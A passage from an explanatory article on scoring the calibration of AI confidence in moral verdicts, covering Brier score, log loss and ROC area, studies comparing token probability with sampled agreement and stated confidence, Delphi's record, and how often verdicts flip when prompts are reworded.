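Something close to this happens in real tests. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of maths problems right and stated 100% confidence on all of them, so its calibration error was only 0.064. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to state calibrated confidence. On a reading test, its calibration error was 0.023, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong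 ones.

Calibration error also depends on where the bins begin and end. If the tester moves the boundary in the example from 0.75 to 0.80, the error for stated confidence rises from 0 to 0.10, although no verdict or confidence has changed.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the majority agrees with the verdict and 0 if it doesn't:

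Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If a verdict has a 60% chance of matching, the expected score is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.28 for a confidence of 0.8.

A poor Brier score can come from confidence that is at the wrong level, confidence that fails to separate good verdicts from bad ones, or outcomes that are hard to predict, and the score alone can't distinguish these causes. If a verdict has probability p of matching, its lowest possible expected score is p(1 − p), so even a perfect forecaster scores worse on a test full of contested acts.

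Log loss, another name for cross-entropy, is strictly proper too, but punishes confident mistakes more heavily:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Raising the confidence in the faked-foul verdict from 0.95 to 0.999 would increase its Brier score only from 0.90 to 1.00, but its log loss from 3.0 to 6.9. A confidence of 1.0 in even one wrong verdict makes the log loss of the whole test infinite. This matters most for agreement rates, which reach 1.0 whenever all the sampled answers match. Testers can cap confidence at a value such as 0.99, but they should report the cap because it affects the result.

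The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen verdict that matches the majority has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The example has eight matching verdicts and two non-matching ones, which make 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Token probability gives the unwanted gift lower confidence than all eight matching verdicts and the faked foul lower confidence than four of them, so its ROC area is 12/16 = 0.75.

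The ROC area can't detect overconfidence, because halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. It is also unreliable when a model makes few mistakes, since every pair in the example includes one of just two wrong verdicts.

### Majority labels against vote shares

To score against the votes, the tester treats each of the 200 votes as a separate outcome. If a share v of people gave the model's verdict, the Brier score for one act is:

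Brier score = v(1 − c)² + (1 − v)c²

For log loss, v replaces y in the formula above. For calibration error, the mean vote share in each bin replaces the share of verdicts that match the majority. For ROC area, each of the 130 votes that agree with the model is paired with each of the 70 that don't.

| Standard and measure | Token probability | Agreement rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
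| Majority: calibration error | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Majority: Brier score | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Majority: log loss | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Majority: ROC area | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Votes: calibration error | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Votes: Brier score | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Votes: log loss | 0.92 | infinite (0.62 if capped at 0.99) | 0.70 |
| Votes: ROC area | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

When scored against majority labels, token probability has the best Brier score, log loss and ROC area. Against the votes, it has the worst calibration error and Brier score, and its log loss is worse than the 0.69 that always answering 0.5 would give. The agreement rate has the worst calibration error and Brier score against majority labels, but the best of both against the votes.

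For example, token probability gives "rude" 0.92 for the ignored phone call. Most of the 20 people agree, so its Brier score against the majority is only 0.006. But eight disagree, so its average score against the individual votes is 0.34. The agreement rate of 0.6 scores 0.16 against the majority and 0.24 against the votes.

ROC area is the only measure that puts the three estimates in the same order under both standards. Token probability ranks the acts best but is too high almost everywhere. It could therefore suit a tester who only wants to send the most doubtful verdicts to a person, or who has enough human votes to recalibrate it.

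A model whose confidence equalled the vote share on every act would still score imperfectly, because voters disagree. Its Brier score would be 0.18, its log loss 0.52 and its ROC area 0.78. Its calibration error against the majority labels would be 0.15, worse than token probability's 0.12. This supports Baan and colleagues' objection to such labels.

Tao and colleagues still find calibration error useful if computed against labels drawn from the votes, because it then measures the overconfidence a user would notice when comparing the model with one random person. They report it alongside the Brier score and log loss, which penalise any departure from the vote shares.

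Ten verdicts are far too few to compare the estimates reliably. If the phone call were dropped from the list, the agreement rate would overtake stated confidence on the Brier score against the majority. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a tester can draw a new list of acts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference between two estimates' scores. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the interval that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the interval includes zero, the tester can't conclude from it which estimate is better.

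### Conflicting results on factual questions

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than conditional probabilities for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often halving the calibration error. Its questions covered trivia, science and common misconceptions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) concluded that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence.

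The two studies compared nearly the same things, because Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities from ten sampled answers. Some of the disagreement comes from the prompt. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* tested GPT-3.5 on five sets of questions, with these averages:

| Estimate | Calibration error | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
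| Stated confidence in each of several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.187 | 0.730 |

Agreement clearly beats the first kind of stated confidence. The second kind uses a prompt that Tian and colleagues had tested, which asks for several possible answers and the probability of each. Its calibration error is slightly lower than agreement's. Agreement is better at ranking, but much of its lead comes from one set of maths problems. Without them, its average ROC area is 0.68, against 0.67 for the second kind of stated confidence.

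The two measures also favored different estimates on the study's business ethics exam. Stated confidence in several guesses had the lower calibration error (0.124 versus 0.207), but agreement had the higher ROC area (0.790 versus 0.733). Stated confidence would therefore be the better choice here for estimating the chance that an answer is correct, and agreement for finding likely mistakes.

A tester can also combine stated confidence with agreement by weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence. If three answers are "rude" at 0.9 and two are "okay" at 0.6, the agreement rate is 0.60 and the weighted rate is 2.7 / 3.9 = 0.69. For GPT-4 on the ethics exam, weighting raised the ROC area from 0.563 to 0.844 but also raised the calibration error from 0.132 to 0.202. Averaged over all six question sets in that comparison, the ROC area was the same with and without weighting.

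### When the measuring protocol decides the winner

The way a tester reads token probabilities can also change which estimate looks better. Kim and Kang (2026) showed this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* by scoring the same answers in different contexts. They asked five open models for a best guess on each question in four sets of factual questions, and for the probability that the guess was correct. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers.

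The researchers then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same, and changed only the text preceding the answer when they measured its token probability. One version used just the question followed by "Answer:", and another used the original prompt that had produced the answer. Because answers could be several tokens long, the researchers took the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, which doesn't penalise longer answers.

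| Average over 20 combinations | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ROC area, token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ROC area, stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

On average, stated confidence ranked answers better after the bare question, while token confidence ranked them better after the original prompt. The ROC gap between them averaged 0.145 in size after the bare question, and changing the context changed the gap by 0.189. The corresponding figures for calibration error were 0.304 and 0.287. On each measure, the better estimate changed in eight of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear changes.

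Most of the shift came from the prompt's instruction. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess was enough to erase the average lead that stated confidence had in ranking, even though the instruction didn't mention confidence. Two testers who both leave out the request for confidence could therefore still reach opposite conclusions.

The effect may be smaller for forced moral verdicts, where the answer is a single label. When Kim and Kang had the models choose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the better ranker never changed. The calibration gap moved by 0.057 or less for four of the models, but by as much as 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B. They tested only factual questions, without written reasoning or an agreement rate, and mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion.

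Marking answers by a stricter rule also changed the calibration gap, by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. Moral verdicts are marked against a human standard, and in the invented example, changing that standard reverses the order of the estimates.

Kim and Kang recommend reporting the full prompt, the marking rule and a ranking measure alongside calibration error. They also advise setting any cutoff using the same prompt as the deployed system. A filter that blocks an agent's actions when confidence is above 0.9 could behave very differently if rewording the prompt shifted average confidence as much as it did in their tests.

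### Reasoning models

Token probability is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning. One approach is to average it over every token in the reasoning and the answer, but that mostly measures how predictable the writing is. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compared such averages with stated confidence for eight open models on four sets of maths problems. Calibration error averaged 0.350 for stated confidence, 0.393 for the geometric mean of the token probabilities and 0.424 for their ordinary mean.

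Stated confidence had a lower error than the geometric mean in 22 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set, but the result depended on the model. On one set, Gemma3-12B's error was 0.243 with stated confidence and 0.415 with the geometric mean. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence did worse on the same set, with an error of 0.478 compared with 0.381 for the geometric mean. Li and colleagues got a much lower error, averaging 0.130, by counting the points in the reasoning where two models' predictions for the next token differ sharply.

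These errors are more useful for comparing the estimates than for judging how overconfident the models are. With Qwen2.5-7B, the geometric mean's error was 0.436 on a set where the model got 76.1% right and 0.428 on one where it got 12.6% right. If the model's confidence was usually high, the second error should be far larger. The errors may be close because the researchers scored a similar mix of right and wrong answers on each set.

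Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled answers from three open reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5. Rewarding one of the models for calibrated confidence lowered its calibration error but did not improve its ROC area, because the model mostly switched between a few numbers it used often.

A fair comparison also needs all three estimates to describe the same answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) applies token probability and ten-sample agreement to one fixed set of replies, but takes stated confidence from separate replies written in a format that asks for it. If stated confidence does better in such a test, it could be because the format changed the answers.

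### What is known for moral verdicts

No published study appears to have scored all three estimates on the same moral items. Senthilkumar and colleagues tested token probabilities and Russo and colleagues tested repeated answers, but they used different models and dilemmas, so their results can't show which estimate is better. The business ethics exam tests knowledge of a subject more than moral judgment.

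Medical diagnosis may be a closer parallel to moral judgment than trivia is, because the same symptoms can fit several diseases. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, compared 27 methods of estimating confidence: ten based on token probabilities, 13 on consistency between samples and four on the model's own assessment. Some of the self-assessment methods did better than the others on two sets of doctor-patient dialogues but were much weaker on cases from licensing exams. If the best method can change between two kinds of medical case, a result from trivia is a poor basis for choosing a method for moral verdicts.

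For a one-word verdict without reasoning, token probability and the agreement rate at a temperature of 1 should nearly match. A tester who finds a large difference should check the set-up for mistakes before treating it as a real result. Comparing the two is informative only when the sampled answers include reasoning.

Until someone runs the three-way test on moral items, a tester has to choose mainly by practical limits and known weaknesses:

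| | Token probability | Agreement rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One run per verdict | Ten or more runs per verdict | One run, or two with a follow-up question |
| Access needed | Probabilities of the verdict labels | Text replies and control of the temperature | Text replies only |
| Typical failure | Near-certainty on contested acts; large changes with the prompt | A repeated mistake looks like certainty; small samples are noisy | The same few high, round numbers for most acts |
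| Best use | Forced one-word verdicts, after a check against human votes | Verdicts that follow written reasoning | Closed models and tight budgets, after a check against human labels |

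## What the record of Delphi shows about overconfidence

Delphi's makers published its accuracy on a large collection of everyday judgments, the public sent it more than four million queries, and outside researchers tested it with questionnaires from moral psychology. This record contains many wrong, strange and biased verdicts, but very little about how confident Delphi was in them.

### How Delphi works

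Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Training T5 on six sets of commonsense questions produced a model called Unicorn. Jiang and colleagues started from Unicorn because judging an act often takes ordinary knowledge of the world, such as what happens when a child touches an electric socket with a coin. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their compilation of 1.7 million examples from existing datasets.

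The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples contain far fewer separate judgments. About 87% of the examples come from Social Chemistry, a collection of 292,000 rules of thumb, one of which is that it's rude to run a blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues multiplied these by turning acts into questions, adding background, varying the grammar and writing negated versions. Other examples come from ETHICS, which left out divisive topics such as mercy killing, and Moral Stories, in which workers wrote a moral and an immoral act for each norm. The rest come from a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness and about 28,000 paired comparisons from SCRUPLES.

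For each act, Delphi returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase, such as "It's rude". Neither indicates how confident Delphi is in its judgment. "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual, so a model can be certain that eating an apple is discretionary. A harsher phrase, such as "It's disgusting", doesn't indicate more confidence than "It's rude".

### What the accuracy figures leave open

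Delphi's headline result of 92.8% is the share of its phrases that human raters found plausible, with three raters voting on each. This standard is probably easier to meet than matching people's own judgments of the act, because the raters saw Delphi's answer first.

GPT-3's 60.2% is the accuracy of its class labels, not the share of its phrases that raters accepted, and its prompt contained no examples. Delphi averaged 95.8% on class labels. When the prompt included 30 examples, raters accepted 82.8% of GPT-3's phrases, so the fairest comparison puts Delphi ahead by 10 percentage points instead of 33.

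Accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on a given test. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if 93.5% of verdicts match the standard, mean confidence can be too high by at most 0.065. The table applies this limit to four results. The third comes from 259 acts that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test the effect of added context, as when "killing a bear" becomes "killing a bear to save a child". GPT-3 got at most 75.4% of those right. The fourth is Delphi's accuracy on a harder test set that differed from its training data, as cited in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022).

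| Test | Verdicts that match | Largest possible overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Bank acts, good and discretionary merged | 93.5% | 0.065 |
| Norm Bank acts, three classes | 80.4% | 0.196 |
| 259 acts with added context | 88.7% | 0.113 |
| Harder set, good and discretionary merged | 84.3% | 0.157 |

Delphi therefore can't have been badly overconfident, on average, about acts like those in its training data when its judgments are scored with two classes against the crowd's labels. It could have been more overconfident on the other tests, where its accuracy was lower, but the accuracy figures don't show whether its confidence fell too.

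These limits don't apply when a model's confidence is compared with vote shares, since the model can match every majority label and still be badly overconfident by that measure.

### The missing calibration figure

The 2025 journal paper by Jiang and colleagues reports accuracy throughout, but its text gives no calibration error for Delphi and no reliability curve (a plot of confidence against the rate of agreement).

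The paper comes closest to addressing overconfidence in a test on difficult queries from the public demo. Five people judged each query, and the researchers scored the unanimous cases separately from those where the judges disagreed. For both groups they measured accuracy against the majority label, which they defend as a sound basis for comparing models "especially in morally ambiguous cases". But this measure is least informative in ambiguous cases, because it ignores both the size of the majority and the model's confidence.

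Other systems can use Delphi's judgments successfully even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a small language model propose several versions of a story's next sentence and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the finished stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives on measures such as care and fairness. For this task, Delphi only had to rank the candidate sentences correctly.

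Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi to steer game-playing agents away from harmful acts. An agent that only compared the available acts with one another would need only Delphi's ranking of them, unlike a filter with a fixed confidence cutoff.

Without a measured calibration error, the evidence that Delphi is overconfident is that it gave unqualified verdicts on questions that deserved doubt. This is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a model can give the same unqualified verdict whether it is nearly certain or hesitant.

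### Flat verdicts on doubtful questions

In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan asked Delphi about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi's answers were "reasonable" for $15, "okay" for both $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion.

People would probably disagree about $15 million, so a model calibrated to their votes would have only moderate confidence in "okay". Delphi may have had only moderate confidence too. With three classes, the winning one can have a probability as low as 0.34, and a user would see the same "okay" at 0.34 as at 0.99. The answer therefore doesn't show whether the model had any doubt.

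Allen and Karlan describe an early version of Delphi that condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. Users found such cases by searching for word combinations that would produce silly answers, and the funniest spread on social media. If only 1% of four million answers were bad, there would still be 40,000 to share. A collection of bad answers therefore can't show how often Delphi was wrong, let alone how often it was wrong at a given level of confidence.

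Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically, and some of their results are more informative than the anecdotes. They used version 1.0.4 through the public website, which returned only a class and a phrase, so they couldn't measure Delphi's confidence either.

One test gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people had rated such acts 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi classified 11 of the 16 as wrong and none as discretionary.

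These results show some overconfidence on these acts. If "not wrong" is the human standard, at most five of Delphi's 16 verdicts match it, or 31%. Delphi returns the most likely of three classes, which must have a probability of at least one third, so its mean confidence was at least 0.33 and it was overconfident by at least 0.02. If it was certain every time, it was overconfident by at least 0.69. The test can't show whether overconfidence was a serious problem, because this range is so wide and the test covered only 16 acts of one unusual kind.

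Delphi also gave unqualified verdicts on questions where people are known to disagree. Fraser and colleagues tested it on five stories about disgusting acts that harm nobody, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Delphi called all five acts wrong, although people in the United States and Brazil had judged them differently in the original research, depending on their culture and social group.

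On abortion, the early demo reportedly answered "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues compare these answers with a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal. Legality and morality are different questions, but if moral opinion splits similarly, neither answer warranted confidence much above 0.6.

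Some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other, so a tester can tell that some were wrong without collecting human votes. For example, Delphi disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, but also with the statement that such an action may be wrong, so one of these verdicts must be mistaken.

### Two possible causes

If Delphi was overconfident, its training labels may be one cause. Suppose ten training examples describe nearly the same act, and people are split 60 to 40 on whether it is rude. If each example is labelled with one person's judgment, about six will be labelled "rude" and four "okay", and a model minimises log loss by giving "rude" a probability of 0.6. If each is labelled with the majority judgment, all ten will be labelled "rude" and the best probability is 1. Training on one label per example can therefore preserve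 disagreement if the labels are different people's individual judgments.

Parts of the Norm Bank probably hide disagreement. ETHICS left out divisive topics. In Moral Stories, the label was fixed before a worker wrote the act, so nobody voted on the label. Each *SCRUPLES* comparison was reduced to a single choice, although at least five people had voted on it. Fraser and colleagues suspect that reducing many annotations to a single label explains why Delphi's answers mostly reflect the values of young, liberal, highly educated Americans. The workers who supplied much of its training data resemble that group. Fraser and colleagues suggest predicting the distribution of judgments instead, as Lourie and colleagues did.

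A researcher could test this explanation by training two copies of the same model on the same acts, one with majority labels and one with vote shares, and scoring both against new votes. Kohli's experiment with sentence pairs suggests that the copy trained on vote shares would be better calibrated to the new votes, but this still needs to be confirmed for moral judgments.

The other possible cause is the website, which displayed a verdict without a number. This couldn't have affected the model's probabilities, but it could have made users more confident in a verdict than the model's probability suggested. Allen and Karlan worry that ordinary users, who weren't trying to break the system, would credit it with moral authority. Researchers could show one group of readers the verdict "It's okay" and another group the same verdict with its probability, then ask both how many people in 100 would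 agree. The display would be at fault if only the first group overestimated agreement, and the model would be at fault if both groups did because its probabilities were too high.

### What the makers changed

Delphi went online on October 14, 2021. Within days, its makers added a disclaimer, and soon after, they made users tick three boxes to accept terms and conditions. In the terms, they described Delphi as a way to study the limits of modelling people's moral judgments and warned that it could still produce offensive statements. In a blog post, the researchers admitted mistakes and said they were surprised by how hard people tried to expose Delphi's flaws. They also updated the software to block racist and sexist verdicts, and removed a mode that compared two acts.

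Delphi's developers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on additional judgments of 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement by the model as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3%, and Delphi+ reduced it to 0.7%. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%. Two-class accuracy on the Norm Bank went from 93.5% to 93.4%, so that figure alone would not have shown the improvement.

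A third system, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi with explicit moral rules:

1. It rewords the act and splits it into parts. For "mass genocide for greater good", the parts are "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and part, along with verdicts from rules such as "do not kill".
3. It looks for contradictions among these verdicts and discards some of them, keeping as large and consistent a set as it can.
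4. It takes a majority vote of the rest.

Delphi-Hybrid's accuracy rose by 3.7% on the difficult public queries but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. It still returns a verdict without a confidence level. A tester could try using the share of verdicts on the winning side as a measure of confidence, but should count the verdicts before step 3, because discarding contradictions makes the remaining verdicts look more unanimous than they were.

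In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. They report that it calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean, and that its views are mainly those of a limited group of Americans. They describe these problems as bias and a lack of cultural knowledge. A confidence score that was low for unfamiliar customs could have alerted users to some of these problems, but we can't tell from the published verdicts whether Delphi's score would have been low.

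### What a calibration audit should report

An outside researcher could probably still measure Delphi's calibration. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues publish the training and evaluation code in the project's repository, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*. They also offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills in a form and invite requests for access to the model. With that access, a researcher could read the probability of each class instead of relying on the website's unqualified answers.

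The audit should report:

- **The version and the prompt.** Delphi, Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid need separate scores, and so do any filters that the website added.
- **The human votes.** The Norm Bank's labels don't show how divided people are, so the tester should collect at least 25 new votes per act, include contested acts, and describe who voted.
- **How the tester chose the acts.** A random sample of ordinary queries can show how overconfident Delphi usually is. Queries that people wrote to break it need a separate score, because mixing them in would make the result depend on how many the tester included.
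- **Results for two and three classes.** With two classes, confidence in "not wrong" is the sum of the probabilities of "good" and "discretionary".
- **Calibration error, log loss and a ranking measure.** The tester should compute each one against majority labels and again against vote shares.
- **A margin of error.** Several Norm Bank examples can be versions of one act, so when the tester resamples the data to estimate the margin, all versions of an act should stay together. With 1,000 separate acts and 93% agreement, the agreement rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.
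- **Results for each social group and culture.** Delphi's error rate on the human rights statements was 1.3% overall but 6.07% for groups such as poor and homeless people. If its confidence had been 0.98 on every statement, it would have been slightly underconfident overall and overconfident by 0.04 on those groups.

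## Testing whether confidence survives rephrasing

A calibration test usually describes each act to the model in one way, but users describe the same act in many ways. A model is overconfident if it reverses its verdict when the wording changes but stays highly confident. Testers measure this instability with the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the act is reworded without changing its moral content.

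### The procedure

1. Write several variants of each case that keep its moral content. "A person with a free evening ignores a friend's phone call" can become "A friend phones someone who has no plans tonight, and they choose not to answer." It can't become "misses a friend's call", which removes the intention, or "snubs a friend", which adds a judgment.
2. Have people confirm that the variants are equivalent.
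3. Ask the model about the original and each variant, in a new conversation each time and with the same instructions and settings. Count how often the verdict changes.
4. Ask the original question again, word for word, and count how often the verdict changes anyway. This is the retest baseline.
5. Subtract the retest baseline from the flip rate.
6. Add a control in which the moral content does change, such as "A surgeon in the middle of an operation ignores a friend's phone call." The verdict should now flip from "rude" to "okay".

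The baseline matters whenever the tester samples answers. If a model answers "rude" 90% of the time, two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a flip rate of 18% would be no evidence that wording matters. The control is needed because a low flip rate can also mislead. A model that called every act wrong would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also fail to change its answer for the surgeon.

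Small tests give imprecise estimates. For example, if a test of 200 cases finds a flip rate of 9% against a baseline of 3%, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Confirming that variants are equivalent is difficult. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of forum posts, two reviewers read 100 rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all kept the core conflict. But one reviewer flagged unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in eight, and their reported agreement rate implies that only one rewrite was flagged by both.

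A stricter check is to have separate groups of people vote on each version. If 70% call the original rude and 50% call the variant rude, the rewording has changed something that affects their judgment. With 100 votes per version, the difference between two shares near 70% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so this check detects only large changes.

### Five wordings answered at 0.99

Suppose a model judges five paraphrases of the same act, each with 0.99 confidence, and answers "wrong" to four and "acceptable" to the fifth. On the entropy scale used earlier, where 1 bit is an even split between two verdicts, each answer alone has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, which is close to certainty.

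The average probability of "wrong" across the five paraphrases is (4 × 0.99 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.794, and the entropy of that average is 0.73 bits. Each paraphrase alone has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the other 0.65 bits, or 89% of the total, come from the wording. A tester who used only one paraphrase would miss this effect even after sampling many answers, because about 99 in 100 would be the same.

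The averaged confidence of 0.79 is also a better estimate than the 0.99 from a single wording. Let c be the model's probability of "wrong" under one wording, and let y be 1 if most people call the act wrong and 0 if they don't. Then, over all the wordings:

average of (c − y)² = (average c − y)² + variance of c

The left side is the expected Brier score of a randomly chosen wording. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the averaged confidence, which is lower unless every wording gives the same c. In the example, the variance is 0.154. If most people call the act wrong, a random wording scores 0.196 on average and the averaged confidence scores 0.042. If most people call it acceptable, the scores are 0.784 and 0.630.

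A better Brier score doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose two wordings each produce the right verdict 80% of the time, always at 0.8 confidence, and their errors are independent. When the two verdicts agree, they are right 94% of the time, but the average confidence is still 0.8, which is too low. The tester therefore has to check the averaged confidence against human judgments too. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

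Five wordings, like five votes, are a small sample, so the 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.18 even if the paraphrases resemble what users would write.

Like MoralChoice, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* averages over several forms of the question and both orders of the actions. This removes much of the effect of how the tester asks the question, but not the effect of how the scenario is written, because the description stays the same throughout.

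Testers also need to say how they counted flips, because the count can depend on which wording they treat as the original. In this example, if the original is one of the four wordings answered "wrong", only one of the other four flips the verdict, but if it is the one answered "acceptable", all four do. Comparing every pair of wordings avoids this problem. Four of the ten pairs disagree, which gives a flip rate of 40%.

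### How often verdicts flip

Published rates of how often models change their verdicts when a prompt is altered range from near zero to 97%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model write 11 altered versions of each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, then collected about 129,000 verdicts on them from four other models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used 50,000 Moral Machine scenarios. It kept the scenarios the same but varied the labels, the order of the options, the punctuation and parts of the instructions, for a total of 16 prompts.

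Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Two physicians reviewed every case. To test robustness, the researchers reworded the sentences that carry the ethical conflict, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* includes ten scenarios, each in two wordings.

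| Cases and change | Models | Flip rate | Same question asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, with one minor detail or sentence added, removed or changed | GPT-4.1 and three others | 7.5% | Three runs not unanimous on 8.3% of posts |
| Forum posts, retold in neutral first or third person | The same four | 24.3% | As above |
| Moral Machine scenarios, with new labels, order or format | Llama 3.1 70B | 11% to 52% | Not separated from flips |
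| The same scenarios and changes | Llama 2 7B | 14% to 97% | Not separated from flips |
| Clinical dilemmas, with the ethical sentences reworded | Three leading models | Under 9% | 3% |
| Ten short scenarios in two wordings | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | 0% to 10% | Three runs not unanimous on 0% to 7% of 100 scenarios |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for minor edits is within the models' ordinary inconsistency. But their baseline for that inconsistency includes every post where any of three identical runs differs, while they count a flip only when one new answer differs from the most common of the three. With two possible verdicts, a baseline measured the same way as flips would be one third to two thirds as large, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. Minor edits therefore probably did change a few verdicts.

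Retelling the story had a much larger effect. Verdicts flipped on 21.3% of posts rewritten in the first person without the forum's slang, and on 27.3% of those rewritten in the third person. The researchers also reworded the question and replaced forum labels such as "NTA" with plainer ones such as "Others_At_Fault", which may account for some of the flips.

The flip rate also depends on the number of possible verdicts. About 45% of the flips after retelling didn't change whether the model blamed the narrator. For example, a verdict might change from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is". If the only question is whether the narrator is to blame, the flip rate falls from 24.3% to about 13%.

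A model's verdict can depend as much on how it is instructed as on the story. On 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set a model's behaviour. This changed 22.5% of verdicts overall, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1. The sample had equal numbers of posts with each of four verdicts, including the verdicts that change most easily, so the rate on ordinary posts is probably lower.

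### Why the results differ

Oh and Demberg's high rates come partly from models that chose by label or position. With the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", Mistral 7B chose a different outcome on 10% of scenarios when the labels swapped places, but on 78% when the outcomes swapped places. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. A preference for one position fits the results better, because a model that always picked the same label would also choose a different outcome when the labels moved.

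A habit of choosing the first option can look like a moral preference. In the scenario set that Oh and Demberg first replicated, "Case 1" saved the larger group in 75% of the scenarios that varied the number of lives, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favor saving more people. The researchers rebuilt the set so that each outcome was equally likely to come first, and other testers should do the same.

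Larger models were more stable. With the "Case" labels, the average flip rate was 48% for Llama 2 7B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all 16 prompts on only 12.6% of scenarios. This share is lower than the flip rate might suggest because a single flip is enough to exclude a scenario. If each of 15 variants independently flipped the verdict 10% of the time, only 21% of scenarios would get the same verdict under every prompt.

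Difficulty also affects how stable a model's answers are. When Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemma with a choice between killing people and sparing them, Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with "(A)" and "(B)". The model could follow the instructions, so the lack of a clear answer caused much of its instability on the real dilemmas. Still, it got only 64.5% of the easy cases right under every one of the 16 prompts.

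Some of the flips in judgment that Oh and Demberg found were due to chance. They compared their results against an ideal flip rate of 0%, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a model might sometimes flip even when the prompt is unchanged.

The newer models in the table had the lowest flip rates, but they also faced different tests. The evidence from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* is especially thin. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used only ten pairs, and its models gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of them. Even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true flip rate as high as 26%. One researcher wrote the scenarios, and no panel validated them.

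Chandak and colleagues' study is stronger evidence of stability because it has a proper baseline. With that baseline subtracted, rewording flipped at most about 6% of verdicts. Replacing more of the words raised the flip rate only slightly.

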